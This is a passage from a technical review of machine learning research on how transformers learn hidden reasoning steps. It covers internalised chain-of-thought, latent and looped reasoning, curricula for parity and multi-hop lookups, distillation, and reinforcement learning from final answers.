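The 29% is well above the 1% that Bai and colleagues got from answers alone, perhaps because Deng and colleagues had ten times as many examples. On nine-digit problems, the network with internalised steps was 11 times as fast as the one that wrote them out. On eleven-digit problems, it could not internalise all the steps, but it still got more than 70% of the products right while writing out only some of them.

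The method helped less with word problems. On GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics questions, the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral scored 38% after training on answers alone, 51% with internalised steps and 68% with written ones. For Phi-3, which has 3.8 billion parameters, the figures were 28%, 31% and 74%, so internalising the steps recovered almost none of their benefit. The method may work better for multiplication because the procedure is the same every time, whereas each word problem needs its own sequence of steps.

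### A proof for parity

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradually removing the written steps can work for a parity of k bits hidden among n. The steps are the same tree of pairwise products as in Kim and Suzuki's proof. Removing these k − 1 products one at a time would take k − 1 stages. The paper's schedule, Log-ICoT, removes a whole level of the tree at each stage, so it needs only log2(k) stages.

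For k = 16 there are fifteen products, counting the answer:

| Stage | Products replaced by zeros | Products that are targets | What the new layer learns to compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 15 | products of 2 bits |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | products of 4 bits |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | products of 8 bits |
| 4 | 14 | 1 | the product of all 16 |

The transformer has one layer per level. By the time the eight products of two bits disappear from the text, the first layer can already compute them, so the second layer only has to find the right pairs among the first layer's results. However many written steps have been removed, each target depends on two values the network already has, so the gradient towards the correct pair is about 1/n², as it was with fully written steps. In the theorem, each stage uses slightly more than n² new examples and a single weight update. After the last stage, the network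 computes the parity in one pass with an error close to zero.

To get this result, Huang and colleagues simplify the network considerably. As in Kim and Suzuki's model, training changes only the attention weights, and multiplication is built in. They also fix gates by hand so that the first layer can write only to the positions reserved for products of two bits, the second only to those for products of four, and so on. Without these gates, an untrained layer would produce nearly the same value everywhere, creating gradient noise of about 1/n, much larger than the signal of 1/n². Finally, they round the attention weights to whole numbers after every update (quantisation). This keeps the finished layers from changing in response to the tiny gradients they still receive during later stages.

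The gates contain the shape of the tree but not the secret choice of relevant bits. That information comes from the written steps, as in ordinary step supervision. The zeros also matter because they keep a position free for each removed product, where the network can store it, whereas the original method shortens the text.

In the accompanying test, n was 30 and k was 16, which gives 145 million possible subsets. A four-layer network of the kind in the theorem trained for 500 steps at each of the four stages. The loss jumped whenever a level of products disappeared, then quickly fell to near zero. After 2,000 steps the network got every test example right, and each layer put almost all its attention on the two correct inputs of every product. The test used an ordinary optimiser and hundreds of updates per stage, so the result doesn't depend on the theorem's single huge step. It still depends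 on the special network, and for most real problems nobody has a tree of known shape. Huang and colleagues say that a language model would need a rule of thumb for dividing its working into stages.

### Vectors and dots in place of words

A network with internalised steps has to finish the calculation in one pass through its layers. Latent reasoning gives it more passes without making it write anything. The best-known design is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", by Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. A language model normally turns its last internal vector into a choice of token, and that token is its next input. In latent mode, Coconut skips the choice:

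- text mode: next input = the vector that represents the chosen token
- latent mode: next input = the last internal vector itself.

Each latent step feeds the last layer's output vector back into the first layer, so ten latent steps allow ten more sequential rounds of computation. The vector can also carry much more information than a token. A choice among 50,000 tokens conveys at most 16 bits, while the vector consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Hao and colleagues report that one vector can represent several possible next steps at once, which lets the model explore several paths in parallel instead of committing to one. Coconut did better than written steps on some logic problems that require a lot of search.

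A more extreme idea is to have the model write a row of dots, called filler tokens, before it answers. The dots contain no results but, like the spaces between digits in multiplication and the lists of numbers in Greenblatt's tests, they give the network more positions at which to compute. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that transformers could use them to solve two artificial problems that they couldn't solve by answering immediately. Learning to use the dots was difficult, though, and required dense supervision of the hidden calculation.

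Dots add width to the computation but no depth. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* studies a simplified transformer whose attention heads each read one position instead of averaging over positions. The paper proves that computing parity with dots in this transformer takes a number of dots that grows faster than any power of the input length, whereas a written chain only has to be about as long as the input. The proof doesn't carry over to ordinary attention, which can compute parity without dots, but in the paper's experiment dots also didn't help a trained transformer handle longer inputs.

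### Latent steps with only the answer as a target

Latent vectors have no correct values that a person could write down. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why, for problems like parity, training on final answers alone is unlikely to fill these vectors with useful intermediate results.

They say that a target has an interaction of order r if it depends on r tokens jointly and any smaller set of them gives no information about it. With m tokens in the context, the gradient towards each relevant token is proportional to 1/m^r. The noise from a sample of N examples is about 1/(m·√N). For the signal to exceed the noise, we need

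1/m^r > 1/(m·√N), or N > m^(2(r−1)).

Suppose 16 bits contain eight relevant ones. Each written product depends on two earlier tokens. If the first level of products is hidden, and the network has not yet learned to compute them, the next product depends on four input bits. Taking m as 16 throughout and ignoring constants:

| Levels hidden | Order of the next target | Signal | Examples needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
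| None | 2 | 1/256 | 256 |
| One | 4 | 1/65,536 | 17 million |
| Two | 8 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 7 × 10^16 |

The table only illustrates how fast the difficulty grows. There are just 65,536 strings of 16 bits, so a network can eventually see them all. Li and colleagues counted the training steps needed for perfect accuracy on 16-bit parity, and the number rose steeply, to 314,000, as they hid more of the working. When they added a small classifier that had to recover the hidden products from the latent vectors, the number never went above 33,400.

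This seems to contradict the proof for Log-ICoT, where the signal stays at 1/n² even when most of the products are gone. The two results differ in whether the network can already compute a product when it is removed from the text. If it can, the next target still has order 2. Li and colleagues' formula covers the case where the latent vector carries no information, so the gradient signal has to come from the original bits. Their baseline makes that case more likely because its latent token is a single learned vector, identical for every question.

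The formula also helps explain why some reasoning is easy to compress. In one example, a model goes from "Louvre" to "Europe" without passing through Paris and France, because the two words are directly associated. Li and colleagues measured such associations in existing data sets and found that commonsense questions are full of them, while mathematical problems more often have answers that depend on several tokens jointly. They therefore wrote logic puzzles in story form without such associations. A model with 4 billion parameters solved all of the puzzles with written steps, 78% with plain latent tokens, and 95% when training also pulled the latent vectors towards the vectors of the written steps.

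### What supervision repairs

Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tested training on answers alone more directly. They gave GPT-2 a series of latent steps before each answer and trained it on an enlarged version of GSM8K:

| Training | Best accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Answers only, no latent steps | 18.7% |
| Latent steps, answers only (two versions) | 9.8% and 18.3% |
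| Latent steps added gradually, answers only | 18.7% |
| Latent steps gradually replace written ones | 31.2% |
| The same, with a decoder that must recover each written step | 39.1% |
| Written steps | 43.1% |

When the model was trained only on answers, the latent steps made no difference at best. The third row is the most informative because it uses the same gradual schedule as the fourth, but without written steps among the targets. Adding latent steps gradually did not help in that case.

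To find the cause, Chen and colleagues measured how strongly the loss depended on each of six latent steps. Almost all of the gradient went to the first. During training, the latent vectors also moved away from the region where the vectors of written steps lie. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model takes a shortcut through the first step and leaves the rest unused. The measurements fit that conclusion, but it is less clear whether the small gradients cause the later steps to go unused or result from it, since a step that the answer doesn't use will have a small gradient anyway. The usual vanishing gradient problem doesn't explain the pattern, because it would shrink the gradient most at the steps furthest from the answer, and here the earliest step gets the most.

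Coconut avoids the problem through its training schedule, which Chen and colleagues copied for the fourth row. At stage k, vectors replace the first k written steps, and the remaining steps are still targets. The vectors must contain whatever the next written step requires, so they receive a strong training signal from a nearby target. Resetting the optimiser at each stage was again important, as accuracy was only 24.7% without it.

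Other methods give the latent steps targets of their own. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes CODI, a system that trains a model to match the internal vectors of a teacher that writes its steps, and *SIM-CoT* (2025) supervises every latent step separately. The kind of target greatly affects accuracy. When Chen and colleagues forced each latent vector to equal the average of the vectors for the words in the written step, accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.2%. Averaging destroys most of the content, and even a model that received the correct averages got only 41.2% of the answers right, although the correct written steps would almost reveal the answer. The decoder is less restrictive because it only requires that the step can be recovered from the vector. It raised accuracy to 34.9% with one vector per step and to the 39.1% in the table with two.

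But the decoder helped only when combined with the gradual schedule. When the model was trained on just the decoder's targets and the final answers, it reached 18.2%, no better than training without any steps. So a network can store a correct intermediate result and still not use it. In multiplication, by contrast, a similar readout was enough by itself. Chen and colleagues used one small model and mainly one kind of problem, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models.

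The same kind of supervision is behind a recent system that looks at first like an exception. Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, aim to build agents that think "beyond human language" and switch to text only to use tools or give answers. Compared with other agents, theirs performed 10.4% better on average over 11 benchmarks and used 35% to 55% fewer tokens. Its latent steps, however, begin as ordinary written solutions. Other models choose which parts of a solution should become latent, and the training loss then pulls each latent vector towards the vector of the word that used to stand there:

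loss = λ1·(1 − cos(r, e)) + λ2·‖r − e‖²,

where r is the latent vector, e is the vector of the correct word and cos measures whether the two point in the same direction. Since every word keeps its own vector, nothing is lost through averaging. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, follows only after this stage. It adjusts the probabilities of the text tokens, because the model does not draw its latent vectors at random and they have no probabilities to adjust. The system is good evidence that latent steps can be efficient, but it did not discover its steps from answers.

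### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, gets its extra computation by applying the same layers several times. If h(r) stands for the vectors at all positions after r loops and f for the block of layers, then

h(r+1) = f(h(r)).

A block of four layers applied six times is 24 layers deep but has the weights of only four. The block can also be applied more times at inference than in training.

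Looping also helps with chained facts. An ordinary transformer may identify a bridge entity only after the layer that stores the next fact has run, but a looped transformer runs that layer again. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, &amp; Generalize*, tested this with 40,000 invented facts and 273,600 two-hop questions, using only the final answers as targets. They excluded 5% of the facts from all two-hop training questions, then asked questions that combined two of those facts.

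An ordinary eight-layer transformer never answered such questions correctly, however long it trained. Its internal vectors came to represent the right bridge entity, but only from the seventh layer onwards. Four layers applied twice, which gives the same total depth, learned to answer many of the questions. With four loops, learning took about 2,000 passes through the data instead of 7,000. The network first memorised its training questions, later solved new combinations of facts it had already seen in other combinations, and only long after that combined facts it had always seen separately.

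Here gradient descent did find a hidden step from answers alone. But the chain had only two hops, and the training data included the individual facts, so the network had seen each hop as a separate question with its answer.

### Thirteen hops in six loops

For longer chains, depth does not solve the training problem, because the early steps are still of little use until the network can do the later ones. Kohli and colleagues cite experiments by Yao and colleagues (2025) in which the amount of data required grew exponentially with the number of hops. In those experiments, a curriculum that moved from short chains to long ones reduced the problem. Kohli and colleagues used such a curriculum but did not test training without it.

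Their training starts with single facts and two-hop questions. Once the network answers 95% of new two-hop questions correctly, three-hop questions are added, and longer questions follow in the same way. Training ends if the network fails to reach 95% at any length. A question's intermediate entities are never training targets for that question. But the first two hops of a three-hop question form a two-hop question, so the entity they lead to is the answer to a question from the earlier stage.

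With six loops, the network learned chains of up to 13 hops, and with seven or eight loops, up to 16. When the number of loops varied at random between two and eight during training, it learned chains of up to 22 hops. This network needed more than 1.3 million training steps to master chains of up to four hops, but very few more to reach 19, which suggests it had learned a general rule for following one more hop.

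Running additional loops after training extended the range further. The network trained with six loops could follow chains of up to 17 hops, and the one trained with eight could follow 24. Part of that difference arose because the second network trained on longer chains. When both trained on chains of at most 12 hops, they reached 14 and 19. The network's preference for the correct answer rose to a peak and then declined with every further loop, an effect the literature calls overthinking. Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 or 24 layers learned shorter chains than looped ones of the same total depth and could not follow chains longer than those they trained on.

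An earlier version of the experiment gave far more impressive results, with networks trained on chains of up to 40 hops seeming to solve chains of 80. Kohli and colleagues then replaced internal vectors at single positions and found that only the last few relations in the question affected the answer. In that data, different starting points often led to the same entity after a few hops, so the end of the question nearly determined the answer. They rebuilt the data so that no relation leads from two different entities to the same one, which keeps paths from merging and removes the shortcut. The hop counts reported before this paragraph all come from the rebuilt data.

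### A replication, and a look at the steps

Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, repeated the training with the original code and data. They used two methods, one with a fixed six loops and one with a varying number, and trained networks from three new random starting points for each. The fixed-loop networks all completed the 13-hop stage, where Massoli and colleagues stopped them to match the original. With up to ten loops, the longest chains that these networks and the original solved with at least 80% accuracy had 14 to 17 hops. The networks with a varying number of loops reached 24 or 25 hops after training on chains of up to 19, and the longest chain in the test had 25.

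The main findings therefore hold up, but one apparent advantage of varying the loops does not. The original variable-loop network needed fewer loops to answer than the fixed-loop one, but it had also trained on longer chains. When Massoli and colleagues compared the two types after the same 13-hop stage, the variable-loop networks needed at most one fewer loop on short chains and up to one more on chains of 11 to 13 hops. They were also slower to train, taking at least 3,168 passes through the data to complete the stage, compared with 788 to 2,051 for the new fixed-loop networks.

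Massoli and colleagues also tested whether the networks follow the chain. Probes recovered the intermediate entities in the right order, with later ones appearing after more loops. They then gave the original six-loop network pairs of ten-hop questions that ended in the same relations but started from different entities. While it answered one question, they replaced the part of one vector that identified the current entity with the corresponding part from the other question. When they made this change at the second to fifth loop, the network gave the other question's answer in 79% to 97% of cases. Equally large changes in random directions did this in only 10% to 21% of cases. When the other question had reached the same entity by a different route, the replacement left the answer unchanged more than 99.5% of the time.

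The network thus carries out the steps in order, using each result in the next. The evidence for this is much stronger than high accuracy, which the network with the 80-hop shortcut also had. Like the networks in the original study, this one learned through a curriculum, on artificial facts with one token per entity.

### Loops in language models

Several groups have built looped transformers on the scale of language models, including Ouro and the 3.5-billion-parameter Huginn. Kohli and colleagues note that such models often do better than larger ones without loops. Looping does not let a model store more facts, as Massoli and colleagues confirmed in small networks, so the benefit has to come from how the model uses the facts it has stored.

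Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Depth*, measured how the number of loops affects Huginn's ability to write short programs. Huginn solved none of a standard set of 164 programming problems with 4 loops, 12.8% with 8, 24.4% with 16 and 25.6% with 32, so going beyond 16 loops added almost nothing. It is unclear whether Huginn uses its loops to work through intermediate steps. Kohli and colleagues cite one study that found little sign of this in Huginn's internal vectors and another that could distinguish the sequences of vectors behind correct answers from those behind wrong ones.

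Which loop is trained may also matter. Normally the loss applies to the output of the last loop. Takashiro and colleagues instead applied it to whichever loop's output came closest to the target, on puzzles with several valid solutions. One task was to complete a 10-by-10 board with five queens already in place so that no queen attacks another. Over 64 loops, their small network found 91% of the valid boards, compared with 46% under ordinary training. This method needs no labels for intermediate steps. However, the target is a complete board, which gives feedback on every square and is therefore much easier for gradient descent to learn from than a single yes or no.

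All these methods make a model's reasoning harder for people to check, since there is less text to read. Zou and colleagues can translate each latent vector into the nearest word, and the result is mostly readable. But training pushed the vectors towards words, and the translation drops anything else they contain. The looped networks are harder to read. Massoli and colleagues could read the intermediate entities because they knew the correct ones and could train probes to find them. When they instead stopped the loop early and read the network's own output, it showed the starting entity or one of the earlier intermediate ones in at most 6.7% of chains.

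## Learning from final answers alone: easy-to-hard data and rewards

A curriculum that moves from easy questions to hard ones, like the one used to train the looped networks, can help a model find hidden steps that nobody has labelled. A model can also find them through reinforcement learning, in which it tries its own steps and gets a reward if the final answer is right.

### Parity with very few −1s

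Malach and Shalev-Shwartz found that parity becomes learnable when the bits are biased, using bits that were +1 with probability 0.6. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (Cornacchia and Mossel, 2023) uses a much stronger bias in the first stage of a curriculum. In one experiment, the answer is the parity of 20 bits hidden among 100, and each bit is +1 with probability 39/40, so a typical input contains only two or three −1s. When an input contains exactly one −1, the answer shows whether that bit is in the hidden subset, since the parity is −1 if it is and +1 if it isn't.

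More generally, let μ be the average value of a bit and k the size of the subset. The product of the answer and a single bit averages μ^(k−1) if the bit is in the subset, because the bit then cancels out of the parity, and μ^(k+1) if it is not. The gap between the two is

μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1).

With μ = 0.95 and k = 20, the gap is about 0.037, which a few thousand examples are enough to detect. If each bit is +1 with probability 0.6, μ is 0.2 and the gap for the same k is about 5 × 10^−14. The bias therefore has to grow with k. If each bit is +1 with probability 1 − 1/k, the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/k.

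Training on biased inputs alone is not enough, because they almost never contain as many −1s as a uniformly random input. In the experiment, the error on uniform inputs stayed at 50% throughout the first stage, then quickly fell to zero when Cornacchia and Mossel switched the training to uniform inputs. The whole run took 16,000 epochs. Without the curriculum, the same network was still at chance after 25,000 epochs, which is unsurprising given the 5 × 10^20 possible subsets.

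They also prove that, with this curriculum, a two-layer network can learn the parity of k out of d bits for any even k, and that the computation needed grows like a fixed power of d however large k is. That power is 19 for a standard loss. For a less common loss, the bound is roughly d³k⁸.

The curriculum works only if the easy inputs follow the same rule as the hard ones. Cornacchia and Mossel describe functions that equal the parity of one subset of bits when the input has few +1s and the parity of a different subset when it has many. If the first stage uses the wrong bias, the network learns about the wrong subset. They prove that every curriculum with a limited number of stages fails on some function of this kind.

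### When the order matters

Each stage needs labelled examples with the right bias, but in practice the data set is usually fixed. In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) therefore start from one data set in which a small share of the inputs are sparse (they have few −1s) and the rest are uniform. A +1 leaves a product unchanged, so the number of −1s is in effect the length of the problem. Their curriculum trains on the sparse inputs first and then on the whole data set. Sorting the inputs only requires counting the −1s, which took less than a second for ten million inputs.

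Sorting helps because the uniform inputs dilute the signal. If 1% of the inputs are sparse and mixed in with the rest, the gap between relevant and irrelevant bits is a hundred times smaller than among the sparse inputs alone. Detecting a gap that small takes about ten thousand times as many examples, whereas picking out the sparse inputs first requires looking through only a hundred times as many.

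Abbe and colleagues prove that the order of the training data can determine how long training takes. For a parity of six or more bits, with the number of bits in the parity fixed as the input length d grows, the curriculum that starts with sparse inputs needs about d steps. If fewer than one input in d⁴ is sparse, any fully connected network of similar size needs at least about d² steps when trained on the same data in random order. With 100-bit inputs, that is roughly a hundred steps against ten thousand. This gap is small compared with the exponential ones, and the curriculum needs a lot of data, because fewer than one input in a hundred million would be usable in the first stage.

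Their experiments cover less extreme cases. When the target was the parity of five bits among 100, the curriculum saved the most examples when 1% of the inputs were sparse, but it did harm when half were. It also helped mainly with the shortest term of a target. For example, when the target was the sum of a five-bit parity and a separate six-bit parity multiplied by one half, the curriculum sped up learning of the five-bit parity but not the six-bit one.

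### Chains of lookups

Parity is a special case because a shallow network can represent it. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, study a task that seems to need a deeper one. A text might state that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. To work out when John plays, a reader also has to know that a quarterback plays football, which the text doesn't mention. The task alternates between these two kinds of lookup. Each hop uses a hidden table π, which is the same for every question, and then a table σ given in the input:

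answer = σ_k(π_k(… σ_2(π_2(σ_1(π_1(x)))) …)).

Every table rearranges the same N objects. The network has to learn the k hidden tables from questions and answers.

With k hops and N objects, about kN·log N examples contain enough information to identify the tables. For 16 hops and five objects, that is around 130 examples. But the tables in the input are random, so a learner that is missing one hidden table gains almost nothing from knowing the others. Wang and colleagues prove that if all the questions have k hops, any method that learns from approximate averages, as gradient descent does, needs a number of queries or examples that grows like N to a power proportional to k.

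The curriculum starts with one-hop questions and doubles the number of hops at each stage. In the first stage, the first layer of a transformer learns the hidden tables. The second layer then learns to join two single hops, the third learns to join two double hops, and so on, so a 16-hop question needs five layers. Each stage needs about k⁴N⁶ examples, so doubling the number of hops, k, multiplies the examples needed by 16. Without the curriculum, doubling k squares the number of examples needed.

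The proof also works when questions of all these lengths are mixed together from the start. A layer receives no useful gradient until the layer below it has learned its part, so the layers still learn in order from the bottom up. This fits what Abbe and colleagues found with sparse inputs. The network needs plenty of easy examples, and sorting the data by difficulty matters only when easy examples are rare.

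For the proof, Wang and colleagues fix part of each layer by hand and train the rest with single very large steps. They also tested an ordinary transformer with a standard optimiser on four-hop questions. It learned the task from 100,000 examples with one, two or four hops, but not from four-hop examples alone. None of the questions came with labelled steps, but the one-hop questions start at every point in the chain, so their answers reveal each hidden table separately. To train a model this way, whoever builds the data must be able to ask about the parts of a problem.

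### Learning from a half-trained teacher

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. In progressive distillation, the student learns from copies of the teacher saved at several points during the teacher's training. In *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that these unfinished copies can give a student information that the finished teacher does not.

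The task was to learn the parity of six bits among 100. The teacher's accuracy began to rise after about 9.7 million steps and had finished rising by 10.8 million. The teacher had 50,000 hidden units and the student had 100. The student trained on one saved copy of the teacher for a million steps, then on the final teacher. It learned the parity when the copy came from the middle of the rise, at 10.2 million steps, but not when the copy came from the beginning or the end.

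The half-trained teacher's mistakes depend on the relevant bits. During the rise, its outputs correlate with each of those six bits individually and much less with the other 94, so the student receives the kind of signal that biased inputs provide. The finished teacher outputs the parity itself, which gives the student no more information than the correct answers would. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that, for a fixed final error, the number of examples a student needs falls from at least about d^(k−1) to about 2^k·d². With their values of d = 100 total bits and k = 6 relevant bits, and ignoring constants, this is a drop from ten billion to 640,000.

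This makes the parity easier for the student to learn, but the teacher still has to learn it without that help. Panigrahi and colleagues also found the effect beyond parity, in BERT models trained to fill in missing words in text from Wikipedia and books. Midway through the sharp drop in its loss, the teacher relied most heavily on the words immediately around the gap, and a smaller student became more accurate when its training included copies of the teacher from this period.

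### A curriculum for long division

In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Kasliwal (2026) applied a curriculum to school arithmetic. A transformer with about 10.6 million parameters, not counting its vocabulary, learned addition and subtraction first, then the multiplication table, longer multiplications and finally long division. The training data included written working for every problem, so the method combined a curriculum with step supervision.

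After 30,000 steps, the model solved 86.7% of new problems with a single-digit divisor, but only 9.4% of those with a two-digit divisor. It scored 32.6% on the whole division test. An earlier run also used a curriculum, but the model had to guess large parts of the quotient at once in its written working, and it solved one of 25 division problems. With working that produced one digit at a time, the model solved 14 of the same 25.

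The comparison is good evidence that the written steps have to be small. It is weaker evidence for the curriculum, because Kasliwal didn't test the new working without a curriculum and trained each version only once. Multiplication shows the same problem with large steps. For 983 × 43, the model wrote all six partial products correctly, then had to add them in one go and got 43,992 instead of 42,269. It scored 11.2% on the full multiplication test.

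The order of the data also hurt accuracy. When training continued to 50,000 steps, the data file restarted from its beginning, which contained only addition and subtraction, and accuracy on single-digit division fell from 86.7% to zero. Mixing some division into every batch would be the usual remedy, but Kasliwal did not test it.

### One chain in a million

Reinforcement learning doesn't need easier versions of a problem, but the model has to reach a correct answer before there is anything to reward. Suppose a solution takes ten steps with four choices at each, and only one chain of choices works. There are 4^10 = 1,048,576 chains, so a model that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. Prior training makes an enormous difference:

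| Chance of the right choice at each step | Chance of ten right choices | Average attempts per success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.0001% | 1,048,576 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1,024 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 9 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 3 |

The odds are also much better if a wrong choice does not always ruin the answer. If each wrong choice only halves the chance of success, a model that chooses at random succeeds about once in 110 attempts.

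*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) analyses which chains this kind of training can find. Its model has a fixed set of skills, each of which reads the text so far and writes one token. The model picks a skill at each step, and a checker accepts or rejects the final result. Training uses only the accepted attempts and makes the choices in them more likely. It can change how often the model picks each skill, but not the skills themselves.

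For each skill at each step, they define the task-advantage ratio:

ratio = (chance of success if the model picks this skill) / (chance of success if it picks another).

On average, training makes the model pick a skill more often if the ratio is above 1 and less often if it is below 1. Barzilai and colleagues prove that training finds the correct chain if, throughout training, the ratio is at least 1 + α for the correct skill at every step and below 1 for all the others. The number of updates needed grows with the square of the chain's length and in proportion to 1 + 1/α. It also grows as the starting probability of the correct skills falls.

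If each wrong choice halves the chance of success, the ratio for the correct skill is 2 and α is 1, however long the chain is. But the theorem is about the number of updates, and every update uses attempts that succeeded. If only one chain in a million succeeds, the model has to produce about a million attempts for each one it can learn from, even when α is 1.

Parity has the opposite problem. The model goes through d bits and decides whether to include each one in the product. Half of all attempts get a reward, because any wrong subset gives the right answer half the time. A correct decision about one bit helps only if all the other decisions are correct too, so α is 1/2^(d−1) when the model initially chooses at random. With 30 bits, deciding correctly about one bit raises the chance of success from 50% to about 50.0000001%. Barzilai and colleagues think such cases are rare in practice,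 because a wrong step in an ordinary reasoning problem usually makes a correct answer less likely. That is plausible, but they did not measure the ratio in a real language model.

### When rewards teach the wrong steps

Rewards can also lead training away from a solution that the model could easily carry out. In an example from Barzilai and colleagues, the question is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and the model writes two digits. The checker accepts "1, 1" for either question but accepts "2, 2" only when the question is 1, so always writing 1 succeeds every time, while always writing 2 succeeds half the time.

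Let p be the probability that the model writes a 1 at each step. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds when the second is also 1, which has probability p. If its first digit is 2, the second must be 2 and the question must be 1, which has probability (1 − p)/2. The ratio for writing 1 is therefore

2p / (1 − p),

which is above 1 only if p is more than a third. A model that starts with p = 0.4 learns the perfect strategy. One that starts with p = 0.3 learns to write 2 every time. Its success rate rises from 33.5% to 50% and stays there, even though both skills were available and the perfect strategy has only two steps.

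So pretraining affects how fast the model learns and can also determine which solution the rewards reinforce. The proof assumes that training uses only successful attempts and has no term that keeps the model close to its starting point, so the threshold of one third may not apply to other forms of reinforcement learning.

### Learning to go back

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025), in *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence*, treat reasoning as a search. Textbook proofs leave out the failed attempts. For instance, to prove that no positive whole numbers without common factors satisfy a² + b² = 6c², one might first look at remainders after division by 2, which give no contradiction, and then by 3, which do. A model trained only on finished proofs has seen no examples of abandoning an approach that fails.

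In one example, imitating correct solutions fails. The first written step is the parity of half the input bits, which gradient descent can't learn in reasonable time. Each later step multiplies the previous result by one more bit, which is easy to learn. With teacher forcing, the model learns the later steps perfectly, but when it generates the steps itself, it gets the first one wrong half the time, and the error carries through to the answer. The bits cancel so that the answer is the parity of just four input bits, but the model doesn't learn that rule because the one based on the previous step is simpler.

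Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose the Diligent Learner, a method that explores one branch at a time and backs up when a checker rejects it. They prove that it can learn efficiently if the model can learn to do two things. It must produce a correct next step with at least a fixed probability, and once a chain has clearly gone wrong, it must return to the last point from which a solution is still possible. In the parity example, a guess at the first step is right half the time, so a model that can go back soon gets it right.

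With four choices at each of ten steps, a model that could recognise and undo each mistake would need about forty tries instead of a million. In practice, each wrong choice takes more than one try to rule out, because the mistake may show only several steps later. The method also needs correct written solutions to start from and a reliable checker, so it does not learn from final answers alone, although it needs no labels to find the record of failed attempts.

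Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) built a training system on this idea in *Search, Fail, Recover*. They first trained a language model on correct solutions. The model then explored from points near the end of those solutions, where little remained to be done, and later from points closer to the beginning. A checker found the branches that failed, and each failure became a training example of going back to the right place.

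Compared with training on correct solutions alone, this raised the share of solved problems by 72.7 percentage points in a maze-like task, by 17 to 18 points on small Sudoku puzzles and by 13 points on a block-stacking task. In the maze, the model is given only the exits from its current position, so it often has to back out of dead ends, and correct paths contain no examples of doing so. The smaller gains on the other tasks are therefore better evidence of what the method adds elsewhere. All the tasks had exact checkers, which many real problems lack.

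Keeping track of a search can be difficult. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) found that transformers reliably learned to visit a tree level by level, but failed to learn to follow each branch to its end before returning, the order the Diligent Learner uses. The usual way of writing down a search scatters the record of visited branches through the text. Beresnev and colleagues reduce this problem by deleting failed branches from the text and, in one version, leaving a short note about why each one failed.

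### New skills or sharper old ones

Researchers disagree about whether rewards teach language models to solve new problems or only make them more consistent on problems they could already solve. A common test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only makes a model more consistent, pass@1 should rise while pass@k for a large k stays the same.

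Barzilai and colleagues report that in many of the cases Yue and colleagues (2025) examined, training with rewards improved pass@k only for small k, and the trained model often did worse than the original for large k. This suggests that training mostly sharpened what the model had already learned. Foster and colleagues (2025) support this with theory showing that reinforcement learning often cannot succeed unless the original model already produces good answers often enough.

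The example with two digits shows how a model can improve on one measure and get worse on the other. With p = 0.3, the untrained model answers question 2 correctly in 9% of attempts, so in 100 attempts it almost certainly solves both questions at least once. After training, it always solves question 1 and never solves question 2. Its pass@1 rises from 33.5% to 50%, while its pass@100 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

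By contrast, Yuan and colleagues (2025) and Wu and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with rewards can learn to combine skills from pretraining. Barzilai and colleagues say it remains unclear how far such models can learn completely new skills. Their own theory can't resolve this because it assumes that the skills never change.

These findings are compatible, since combining old skills can produce solutions that the original model would almost never have found. In the ten-step problem, a model that makes the right choice a quarter of the time at every step has only about a 0.1% chance of solving the problem even once in a thousand attempts. If it solved the problem reliably after training, this would count as a new ability on a pass@1000 test, even though the model could already take every step.

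## Choosing the initial weights

In the two-digit example, the model's starting probabilities decided which strategy the rewards reinforced. Ordinary gradient descent also depends heavily on its starting point when the gradient is nearly flat. The network that multiplies k weighted sums, which explained the long plateaus in learning parity, shows how heavily. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1. If they all start at w0, they take off after a time of

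1 / ((k − 2) · w0^(k−2)).

For three bits, halving the starting weights doubles the wait. For ten bits, it makes the wait 256 times as long.

### Correlation before training

The neurons of an untrained network already compute something, and the result may happen to correlate with the target. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022), in *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed*, define the initial alignment of a network with a target f as

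INAL = the largest value, over all neurons v, of the average over starting weights of (average over x of f(x)·v(x))².

If the alignment is noticeable, some neuron already predicts the target f slightly better than chance, and training can build on it. Their theorem covers the case where the alignment between f and a single neuron with Gaussian starting weights is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the number of inputs n grows. In that case, noisy gradient descent can't learn to predict f even slightly better than chance in a polynomial number of steps. This holds for every fully connected network of polynomial size whose starting weights are independent draws from one distribution.

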